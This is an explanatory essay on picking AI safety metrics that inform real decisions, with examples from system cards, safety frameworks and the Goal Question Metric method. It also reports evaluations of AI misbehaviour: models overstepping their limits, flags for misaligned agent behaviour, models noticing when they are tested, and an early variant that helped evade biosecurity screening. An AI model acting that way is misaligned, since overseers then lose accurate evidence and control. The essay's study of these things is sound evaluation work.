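# Choosing AI safety metrics for decisions rather than for availability

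## What safety metrics are and when a number informs a decision

An AI safety metric is a rule for turning observations of an AI system into a number that people take as evidence about harm. The observations may be a model's answers to test questions, logs of what users typed, or newspaper stories about chatbots that went wrong. The rule specifies which observations count and how to combine them. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish many of these numbers with each new model, and governments, universities and volunteers publish more. Three common kinds are refusal rates, benchmark scores and incident counts.

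A refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines. In an account of its safety work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving help it should withhold), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so developers often also report over-refusal, which is how often a model declines harmless requests. Anthropic reported both rates together for its model Opus 5 in July 2026.

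A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which evaluators can run on many models to compare them. AILuminate, for instance, grades chatbots on how safely they respond. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use, and every model did worse when testers tried jailbreaks. A refusal rate is also a benchmark score when the requests come from a shared test set.

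An incident count is the number of reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, a public repository whose human editors review each submission, recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically gathers cases from news in many languages, and it recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. The two sources' totals differ largely because they collect cases under different rules, so an incident count, like a test score, depends on the rules used to produce it.

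Refusal rates and benchmark scores appear mostly in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Some are also used in a safety framework, a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, so the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. Incident counts appear in public databases and in the reports of regulators, who have long kept similar records for medicines and medical devices.

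The construct is the property that a metric's designers want it to capture but cannot measure directly, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A proxy is something evaluators measure in place of the quantity they care about. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many safety metrics are proxies for the actual risk. Directly testing a chatbot's contribution to bioterrorism would mean staging an attack, so testers measure whether the model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning in a hypothetical exercise. However, a change in the proxy may not match the change in harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. Validity theory, which psychologists and educational testers developed long before chatbots existed, deals with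 how to tell whether a proxy is good enough. The more basic question of what anyone would do with the number comes first.

### The four parts of a decision-relevant metric

A metric is decision-relevant when at least two of its plausible values would lead a named decision-maker to choose differently. For example, a rain forecast is useful to someone who carries an umbrella only when rain looks likely, but not to someone who carries one every day, however accurate it is. Whether a metric is decision-relevant therefore also depends on who is deciding, what their options are, whether the result is still unknown, and whether it could change their choice.

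Choosing a safety metric should start with identifying the person who will make the decision. Naming "stakeholders" is not enough, because stakeholders as a group do not choose anything. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) begin their procedure for building tests of dangerous capabilities by identifying who will use the results and which decision depends on them. In their worked example, a decision-maker must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. They immediately ask whether the decision will rest on the test result alone or whether experts will interpret the result first. They also assume that this decision-maker cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, which reduces the number of scenarios needed. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear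 plants, for example, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario.

The decision-maker also needs at least two options they could actually take. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some typical choices that test results inform, such as whether to deploy or block a system, give it more or less autonomy, send cases to human review, or roll back a change. If a contract has fixed the launch date and nobody can move it, test results can't affect the date, but they may still affect which safeguards the product has at launch.

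A test result can inform a decision only if it is uncertain beforehand. An evaluator who can predict the score learns almost nothing by running the test. This usually happens because the test is saturated, meaning that nearly all models score near the top. OpenAI's older tests of disallowed content became saturated, so it built harder ones from conversations in which its existing models had responded badly.

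To inform a decision, a metric also needs two plausible results that would lead to different choices, and this is the requirement that published figures most easily fail to meet. The results must be plausible because almost any metric would change a decision at some absurd value. A chatbot that refused only 3% of requests for self-harm instructions, for example, would presumably not be launched. But if everyone involved expects a figure between 96% and 99% and would launch at either end, the figure has no bearing on the launch, even if it is perfectly accurate. One remedy is to write down the connection between results and decisions beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting tests in which evaluators state which concrete decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions.

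Real decisions rest on many pieces of evidence, and a figure that would never change a decision by itself might do so in combination with others. Under the definition, such a figure counts if it could change the choice given what else the decision-maker is likely to know. A figure can also be useful without being able to stop a launch. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on how organisations should combine experiments with other evidence, gives the example of testing a coding assistant on one debugging task. The result can help engineers decide what to repair. Whether the same weakness should block deployment depends on how often users run into it and how serious the consequences are.

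### Six uses for the same figure

People put safety figures to at least six uses, and each has its own decision-maker and its own options.

| Use | Who chooses | Typical options |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | The developer's leadership | Launch, launch with restrictions, delay |
| Choice of safeguards | Safety and product engineers | Which filters, instructions or age limits to add |
| Monitoring after release | The developer or a regulator | Leave alone, repair, withdraw, warn users |
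| Research tracking | Researchers and funders | Which methods to pursue or drop |
| Procurement | A buyer, such as a hospital or ministry | Which product to buy, or none |
| Public accountability | Legislators, courts, journalists, users | Investigate, regulate, complain, leave alone |

Numbers produced for one of these rows get used in others. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) found that static benchmarks, which originated in research, also appear in release criteria, marketing, outside critiques, procurement guidelines and policy debates. The best evidence on how well they serve these other uses is *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 19 people in research, product development and policy. Researchers were mostly content with benchmarks and counted a new method that beat the old one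 as progress. One interviewee said that an academic paper that fails to beat the benchmark does not get published. People in product and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough, which they could not learn from a ranking. One software developer said they had never seen anybody launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark.

Interviewees described bad results that sent engineers back to look for a mistake, and one called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. So a benchmark can inform decisions when scores are low even if it doesn't when they are high. The interviews are two years old and cover a small sample, all in the United States, but the asymmetry makes sense because a bad score on an easy test is hard to explain away, while a good one gives no information about what the test left out.

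Self-harm tests at two companies show that a result can inform safeguards or monitoring even when it doesn't stop a release. When Anthropic tested its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It largely dealt with this by adding a safeguard to its chat product's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the models that ChatGPT received in August, records a statistically significant drop on a test that simulates long conversations with difficult users. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages that complied with self-harm policy was 0.901, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced. Trials with live users, however, showed no rise in bad responses. OpenAI released the model despite the lower simulated score,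 but undertook to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results disagreed.

Medicine offers an older and clearer example of successful monitoring. Weidinger and colleagues note that reports to VAERS, the American database of adverse events after vaccination, helped reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, following COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. The reports did not exist at the time of the original approval, but they were very useful for this later decision.

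Public accountability depends mainly on outsiders being able to compare one company with another. Stanford HAI found that only one of seven prominent models, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the shared benchmarks for safety and related concerns. Developers also run internal tests, and a private test that matches a company's own policy may inform its release decision better than any public benchmark, but it does little to help a legislator judge which of two companies takes more care. OpenAI warns that even its own scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test sets change over time.

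### Available metrics

An available metric is one that somebody chose mainly because its data, test set or automatic scoring already existed. The test set may be in a public repository, or come ready to run in evaluation software such as Inspect and Moonshot. A second language model may be able to grade the answers, which avoids paying human readers. Earlier models may have scores on the same test, so the new score can be compared with theirs. The test may also be cheap to run, though costs vary enormously. Weidinger and colleagues note that older language benchmarks such as SQuAD ran on a laptop within hours, while a single run of HELM, a broad Stanford benchmark, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees and took 20,000 hours of processor time.

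Metrics that are easy to obtain can be useful. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, as nearly all are. A cheap test that engineers can rerun on every version of a model will catch a sudden deterioration that a careful annual study would miss. Others' published results help an evaluator notice problems with the set-up.

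Evaluators go wrong when they choose a metric because it is available rather than because it fits their purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that develops shared methods for testing AI, sensibly puts purpose first. It tells evaluators to state what they are evaluating for before they run anything, and to use cost, compatibility and the existence of earlier results only to choose among tests that already fit that objective. It also warns that a decision to automate grading creates pressure towards constructs that a machine can score, and so towards proxies. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a team with only an afternoon will choose something it can measure in that time.

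Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely wholly or mainly on the proportion of passes and failures, without accounting for how bad a given failure would be. Most use prompts fixed in advance, which the reviewers describe as "optimized for ease of measurement". They judge that the benchmarks do not yield decision-relevant measures of risk. An engineer can still use a pass rate to see that a new version of a model is worse than the previous one.

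A metric can also be designed for one decision and later used for another because it is available. In October 2025, OpenAI had just changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and it wrote new tests for the two problems that its existing tests did not cover. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that scores improved from 0.507 to 0.976 for unhealthy emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The tests suited that purpose, and their automatic grader and history of scores now make them easy to reuse, but the next team to use them may be making a different decision.

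### A chat model for teenagers

Suppose a developer runs a general chat model for adults and is considering whether to admit users aged 13 to 17. It could open the model to them with its present self-harm safeguards, open it with restrictions such as a cap on session length or alerts to parents, or delay. The head of product decides, on advice from the safety team. Opening too early could expose vulnerable teenagers to dangerous replies. Restrictions may drive some teenagers to products with weaker safeguards, and delay would deny them any benefit from the model in the meantime.

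The safety team already knows that the model refuses 980 of the 1,000 self-harm prompts in a public set, a refusal rate of 98%, compared with 96% for its predecessor. Each prompt is a single message written as if by an adult, and another language model scores the responses. This metric was readily available because the test ran overnight and cost very little.

Real developers face a similar choice. OpenAI's August system card included the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm. The company said that the tests concentrate on difficult cases, so the scores don't estimate how often bad responses occur in ordinary use. Anthropic adds that in conversations of this kind, users' intentions are often ambiguous and the appropriate response is not always clear. The invented team's test contains no messages from teenagers, but its scoring rule would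 count a flat refusal as a success even if the user were a 14-year-old who had just admitted to hurting herself.

The head of product in the invented company has not yet said what refusal rate would have made her delay.

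## Tracing published figures back to a decision

The head of product can ask her staff what her 98% figure is for, but a reader outside the company has only the published report and has to work backwards from the figure to the decision it served, if any. Five questions are usually enough, and they work equally well on system cards, press releases and vendors' slides.

### Five questions for any figure

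1. Which decision does the figure inform?
2. Who makes that decision?
3. What result would have changed it?
4. What action follows from the result?
5. Where did somebody write this down before the test?

The answer to the first question should be a choice between options, such as whether to release a model with its current filters or add another. "Ensuring safety" and "tracking progress" are not decisions. If a figure seems to inform several decisions, it is best to audit it separately for each.

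The decision-maker can be someone outside the company. For figures in a launch announcement, it is often the customer, who is deciding how far to trust the product.

The main way to trace a published figure back to a decision is to ask what result would have changed the decision. One way to answer is to replace the figure with another plausible one and reread the conclusion. Suppose a company writes that its model refused 98% of self-harm requests and is therefore ready for release. If the sentence would read just as well with 95%, the company has given no reason to think that the number affected the decision to release the model.

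The question about action is there because a company can name a threshold without tying any action to it. If a score crosses a "threshold of concern" and the company does what it had already planned, the threshold had no effect on the decision.

The last question is whether the company set its standard before it saw the results. People who have already seen a result are good at finding reasons to accept it, particularly when a launch is waiting. An outsider needs a dated document to tell whether the standard came first. A safety framework, a test plan or an earlier system card is enough if it predates the results themselves and not just their publication.

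Turning the answers into a score out of five would be a mistake, because the questions are not equally important. If no plausible result could have led to a different choice, the figure is not decision-relevant, however well the company documents it. A figure that fails only the question about dates may well have informed the decision, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. Because companies keep some decision rules private, an audit of published documents can establish that a company has not shown a link between a figure and a decision, but not that no link existed.

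The invented developer's refusal rate does badly because, although the decision and the decision-maker are clear, nobody has stated what result would change her mind or what would happen next. With 1,000 prompts for each model, the rise from 96% to 98% is probably real (a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points). The safety team has good evidence that the new model declines more of these prompts than the old one did, but it still can't say what that means for teenagers.

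### Three model reports against a reporting standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines questions like these in three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares each with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. The three reports were among the most detailed then available, so other reports from the industry would probably compare less well. They were also published before STREAM, so the companies were not ignoring a standard they knew about.

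STREAM's checklist has 28 items, or 23 if one counts alternatives once, such as the separate items for human and automatic graders. The items include the threat a test relates to, how testers got the model to do its best, and how the company interpreted the results. For most tests, two of the three authors independently judged whether the report satisfied each item fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements, and sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment. They had also helped to write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of good reporting. They accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their assessments.

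Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one of the three reports, and eight were fully met by at least one. This count is generous because it uses the best passage from any report for each criterion. Counts for single tests were lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

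No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include printing an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities and, most importantly here, stating what would falsify the report's conclusions. Under STREAM, developers should say what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance, which is close to the third and fifth audit questions combined. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions.

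Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, whereas OpenAI has "indicative thresholds" that it sets beforehand and uses internally. But a reader of either report could not work out how different results would have changed the overall rating. Reed and colleagues think it especially important to state what evidence would have led to a *higher* risk rating. This seems right, since a higher rating is the one that would hurt the company.

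Developers have reasonable grounds for not binding themselves to a cut-off. The science of these tests is young, the results often conflict, and a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow a cut-off that could turn out to be silly. Reed and colleagues grant this and ask developers only to publish a revisable, indicative set of results that would signal a substantially greater risk than expected. Even a poor forecast of this kind would be useful, because a reader could compare it with what the company did when the results came in.

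A detail that few readers would notice, such as the answer format, can change how two models compare on a test. One test in the comparison, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model troubleshoots problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. On that version, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

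Suppose a company's rule was to commission more demanding studies whenever a new model clearly beat the old one at virology. It would have commissioned them if it had used the harder format, but not if it had used the easier one. Reed and colleagues suspect that the easier format could no longer separate models of this strength and that 59% was its ceiling, though the score doesn't look like one. OpenAI did not ignore SecureBio's advice, which appeared only after the o3 report, and it clearly explained a change of format for another test. But someone who read only the virology result would have concluded that nothing had changed since o1.

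In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, although the virology comparison favors the model because it took an easier version of the test than the experts did. A company should have to discuss such results before concluding that its model is safe, even though beating experts on written questions does not necessarily make a model dangerous. The published comparison gave readers no reason to ask for that discussion.

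### Alarming results and reassuring conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, made a sharper version of this complaint in June 2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that companies publish results that often look strong, then conclude that their models lack dangerous capabilities without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

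OpenAI wrote at the time that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but had not got there. It reported four tests. OpenAI described o3's performance on one as close to saturation, and on the others o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. A company could still consistently hold that o3 was safe, perhaps because these tests measure book knowledge and novices mostly fail for lack of practical skill. But then no score on the four tests could have shown that o3 was dangerous, and the reader needs to know which evidence could have. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI did not say what that evidence would be.

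His other examples include Anthropic's conclusion that its smaller model, Sonnet 4, remained below the company's thresholds of concern for biological weapons. Anthropic mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests supported the conclusion. It repeatedly said that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't help readers who don't know how dangerous Opus 4 is. On cybersecurity, OpenAI said that its models could not yet "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. One of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be sufficient.

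Stein-Perlman also argued that companies often underestimate what their models can do because they test them without useful tools or give them only one attempt. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's own tests gave no good reason to think so. For the audit, a decision rule such as "add safeguards above 50%" is therefore incomplete until it specifies how many attempts the model gets and with which tools.

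Stein-Perlman calls his examples of poor testing cherry-picked, and he can't measure how common the problem is because companies disclose too little. He concedes that DeepMind's results on cybersecurity were low enough to suggest safety. Anthropic also sometimes explained its conclusions. It argued that a model would probably need to succeed consistently on one family of hacking challenges to be of real help in an attack, so failure would count as evidence of safety. This explains how the result supports the conclusion, which lets others dispute the reasoning. His criticism is therefore strongest on missing explanations, its main target, and it does not establish that any of the models was dangerous. His main request would also take little work, since a company that has interpreted its results only has to write the interpretation down.

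### Headline figures from 2026

Reports have improved since then in at least one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has separate headings for evaluations "used to assess" a given capability level and for "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which tests bear on the rating, something Stein-Perlman could not work out from Anthropic's report in 2025.

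The table below applies the five questions to seven results. Three come from OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra, and a fourth comes from its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, through the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of it. One comes from outside testers, in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The Anthropic row draws on the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The Google row repeats the 2025 case, so it shows older practice. Somebody chose every result except Google's for a summary or an announcement, where most readers will see it. The seven are not a random sample, so the proportion that pass can't be generalized to other reports.

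| Result | Reported by | Decision and decision-maker | What would have changed it | Action | Written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical" for cybersecurity | OpenAI | Which safeguards to require; OpenAI | A lower rating | Stronger safeguards | Yes, in the safety framework |
| GPT-6.2 Astra reaches "High" for AI self-improvement | Mowshowitz | How closely to monitor the model; OpenAI | A lower rating, as GPT-6.2 Sol received | More monitoring and alignment checks | Yes, in the safety framework |
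| Early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refuses to help evade screening | SecureBio | Whether to change the model before release; OpenAI | Frequent refusals, as from GPT-6 Astra | A new variant | No rule given with the result |
| GPT-6 Astra oversteps its limits in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Whether to delegate work to it; customers | No level given with the result | Delegate with more confidence | No rule given with the result |
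| GPT-6 Astra draws about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None named with the result | No level given with the result | None named with the result | No rule given with the result |
| Mythos 5.1 reaches the first biological threshold but not the second | Anthropic | Which biological safeguards to use; Anthropic | Reaching the second threshold | Kept the same safeguards | Yes, but check the dates |
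| Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests | Reed and colleagues | Whether the model is dangerous enough to need more safeguards; Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The ratings are the easiest to trace to a decision, because safety frameworks exist to link levels of capability to safeguards. OpenAI describes a model at the "Critical" level as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It first thought that Astra might reach this level, then gathered more evidence and decided that it did. The result was uncertain beforehand and had consequences. However, OpenAI's description specifies an ability rather than a score, so somebody still has to judge which scores indicate that ability.

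A rating can become irrelevant to a decision within a few months. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra for cybersecurity in November, its predecessor was already rated "Critical", so few could have expected a more capable successor to be rated lower. The rating for AI self-improvement was more informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached "High" and the cheaper Sol, released alongside it, did not. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at that level, and the company stepped up its monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting the rating instead of dodging it, but doubts that the extra measures would be enough if they really mattered.

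SecureBio's finding is the best example of a refusal result that led a developer to change a model before release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also uses separate automatic classifiers to screen for dangerous biology. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although GPT-6 Astra had usually refused under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests, and released the model on 17 November.

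With all its production safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request on this benchmark both before and after the repair, so testing only the finished product would have shown no change. The benchmark informed a decision because SecureBio also ran it on a configuration in which the model could fail. That configuration's perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence than its bad score before, since OpenAI by then knew what kind of request had got through. No public rule connected the result with the repair, so the benchmark fails the last audit question, but this seems forgivable when both the result and the response are on record.

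In a similar case from OpenAI's own card, the company saw that the GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted what the models refuse. Mowshowitz reports that this partly solved the problem.

The comparison of 0% with 48% is harder to trace to a decision. OpenAI built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, to measure whether a model oversteps its limits when it meets a difficult or impossible task. The OpenAI announcement presents the result as a reason for customers to delegate work to Astra with more confidence. The drop is large, and a customer could not have guessed it, but the announcement leaves customers to work out what rate would be acceptable. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts might reasonably object to 5%, while a hobbyist might not mind 20%. OpenAI also cautions in the system card that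 an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

In the public record, the incident behind the test had much clearer consequences than the percentage that came out of it. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

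To count serious flags, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The large number of realistic tasks is a strength. But OpenAI doesn't state how many flags GPT-5.6 Sol drew, and a model could draw half as many and still be far too unreliable to release.

Anthropic's row shows why the dates matter. Its policy distinguishes a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons from one for help with new ones. Mythos 5.1 reached only the first, so Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it already had. Fable 5.1, the same model with additional safeguards, went on general release. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in November, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everybody because of its safeguards.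 The link from rating to safeguards to access is clear. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a recent change to the threshold for new weapons, and the system card is dated 1 September. Anthropic was right to announce the change, but a careful reader would want to know whether the company made it before or after seeing Mythos 5.1's early results.

These three companies are also far from typical. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined Hugging Face's 500 most-downloaded models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. However, many of the safety sections gave only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, without saying how anyone had tested it or in what conditions it failed, so an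 auditor has no figure to start from.

### How available metrics get chosen

Bad faith is seldom needed to explain why capable people keep publishing figures that fail the audit. A team that takes a sensible step at every stage can easily end up with a metric that nobody chose for the decision at hand.

The easiest step is to reuse a dataset that other people already know, because a team that uses an obscure one has to explain it to colleagues, reviewers and journalists. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger et al., 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, and examined which ones developers used when releasing models and which appeared in popular benchmark suites. Dataset choices were idiosyncratic and covered only a small fraction of what was available. The review also found a clear lack of naturalistic datasets, which resemble what users really type.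 A team working on the teenage example would want such a dataset and would probably have to build it.

The people who built the familiar datasets often used convenience sampling, which means they chose items because they were easy to get and not because they represented the thing of interest. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found convenience sampling in 27% of them, or about 120. They also found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as reported by Ulurmak and Kurban in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Missing uncertainty estimates are much easier to fix than convenience sampling, because anyone can calculate an interval around a refusal rate, as above for the invented developer, but no calculation can turn prompts written by adults into a sample of what 14-year-olds write.

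Once a team has run a test on one model, it has a strong reason to run it on the next. Often the only context for a figure is a comparison with an earlier model, as with Gemini's scores in 2025 and Astra's flags in 2026. This comparison is useful to engineers, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release, since a model can be safer than its predecessor and still fall short, or be slightly less safe and still acceptable.

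The same test also becomes less informative over time. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, so choosing a newer test helps only modestly. Models may also get better at noticing that they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, while scoring about the same on most tests of alignment. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and infers from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. Whether or not that is right, an unchanged score no longer means the same thing if the model has become better at recognising the test.

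Companies also have commercial reasons not to tie published scores to decisions. A company gets a good headline from publishing a rising score, but it gains little from publishing the score at which it would have delayed a launch, and critics could then hold it to that threshold. According to Reed and colleagues, developers may also keep quiet about their methods because the details are commercially valuable or could help attackers, and they sometimes test under considerable time pressure. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that raised similar concerns about incentives and gaming.

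Users do not seem to apply much counter-pressure. Chae and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how fully its card discussed safety and governance. Many things affect downloads, so this doesn't show that users are indifferent to safety, but it gives developers little reason to expect that better documentation will win users. The documentation did vary by company, so a company's own habits apparently matter more than outside demand. This is mildly encouraging, since a company can change its habits without waiting for the market.

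Evaluators are also drawn to measures that a machine can grade, as NAAIMES warned in July 2026. Google DeepMind's biology results from 2025 seem to be an example. The company based its reassuring conclusion on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could get someone through the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by people trying to get dangerous help, which seems much more relevant to the decision than any quiz. But it published results only from six multiple-choice tests, which a computer can mark in seconds and which are easy to chart.

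NAAIMES advises evaluators to treat the use of automatic grading as a decision in its own right, to check the grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and to combine automated tests with periodic human review. The invented safety team could start in an afternoon by having a clinician who works with adolescents read 50 of the 980 refusals that the grading model counted as successes. If many of those would have left a distressed 14-year-old with nowhere to turn for help, the head of product would learn of a problem that the 98% figure does not measure.

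## Stating the decision before choosing the measure

Having a clinician read the refusals would improve a metric the team already has. The head of product could also start by writing down what she has to decide, then work out what to count. Software engineers have had a procedure called Goal Question Metric for this since the early 1980s, and an international standard later added a way to connect the resulting number to an action.

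### Goal Question Metric

The method came out of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where researchers in the late 1970s were studying programmers' changes to flight dynamics software and had to decide what to record about each one. *A Methodology For Collecting Valid Software Engineering Data* (Basili and Weiss, 1983) describes six steps. The investigators establish their goals, write down the questions they want to answer, define categories for the data, and design a form for recording them. They collect data only in the fifth step, checking them while the work is still going on, and use them in the sixth to answer the questions.

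The questions connect a goal, which is a judgement about what matters, to quantities that somebody can record. One goal in the paper is to evaluate how easily programmers can change a piece of software. Its questions include whether it is clear where a change belongs, whether changes stay within a single module, and how much effort the average change takes. The last has an obvious unit, hours of work, but the first has none until the investigators decide what counts as clear. Writing the questions also makes the investigators think about the analysis before they have data.

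Basili and Weiss allow investigators to discard a goal if they can't write questions for it or find adequate measures for it. This is dangerous for safety work, where the goals that matter most may be the hardest to measure. It would be better to keep such a goal on the list and mark it as unmeasured, so the decision-maker knows nobody has checked whether it is being met.

Basili, Gianluigi Caldiera and Dieter Rombach later gave goals a standard form, which van Solingen and Berghout (1999), in *The Goal/Question/Metric Method*, reproduce in a practical guide for software companies. A goal has five parts:

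- the object, or what people will measure
- the purpose, such as to understand, control or improve it
- the issue, or which quality of the object matters (the guide calls this the "quality focus")
- the viewpoint, or whose concerns the measurement serves
- the context in which the measurement takes place

In one of the guide's examples, the object is a delivered product, the purpose is to understand it, the issue is its reliability and what affects it, and the viewpoint is the project team's. The team would want to count failures by module to find out where to make repairs. From a customer's viewpoint, the same goal would lead to different metrics, such as how many hours a week the product isn't working.

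Before collecting data, the team also writes down the results it expects. In the same example, the team predicts that 60% of failures will be minor, 30% major and 10% fatal, and that more thorough reviewing will reduce the minor ones. This stops people from deciding afterwards that they knew the answer all along. It also shows beforehand how uncertain the result is.

In his foreword to the guide, Basili contrasts this "goal-based" approach with a "metrics-based" one that starts from a collection of things to count. He admits that his approach is harder, because an organisation has to make its own goals explicit. But starting from things to count tends to produce data the organisation doesn't need and miss some that it does. This happened at Schlumberger's division for petrol-station equipment, where van Solingen and Berghout gained much of their experience, when the division first took its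 measures from general quality procedures and a standard model of how mature a software organisation is.

Missing data are the worse problem because people often can't recover them later. In an early study to characterise programming errors, Weiss wanted to know, during the analysis, what fraction of the errors came from changes that programmers made for some other reason, such as adding a feature. None of the study's goals concerned such changes, so nobody had recorded them.

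Basili later extended the method to evaluating development methods and tools in general, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Software Methodology* (1985). *The TAME Project* (1997), a reprint of a paper from the 1980s, describes how researchers at the University of Maryland built it into a wider model of planning and analysis. Briand, Morasca and Basili, in *An Operational Process for Goal-Driven Definition of Measures*, added a check that a measure behaves as the attribute it is meant to measure should. For example, a measure of a program's size shouldn't fall when someone adds code. The original method has no such check, so a team can carefully derive a metric from a goal and still end up measuring something else.

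### Three projects at NASA

Basili and Weiss applied the method to three projects in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory. One goal was to characterise changes to the software so that projects could be compared. Questions that suit this goal include how many changes were made for each reason, how the changes were spread across the system and how much effort they took. Programmers who changed the shared program library had to fill in a two-sided form, mostly by ticking boxes, and an analyst then interviewed them about anything doubtful.

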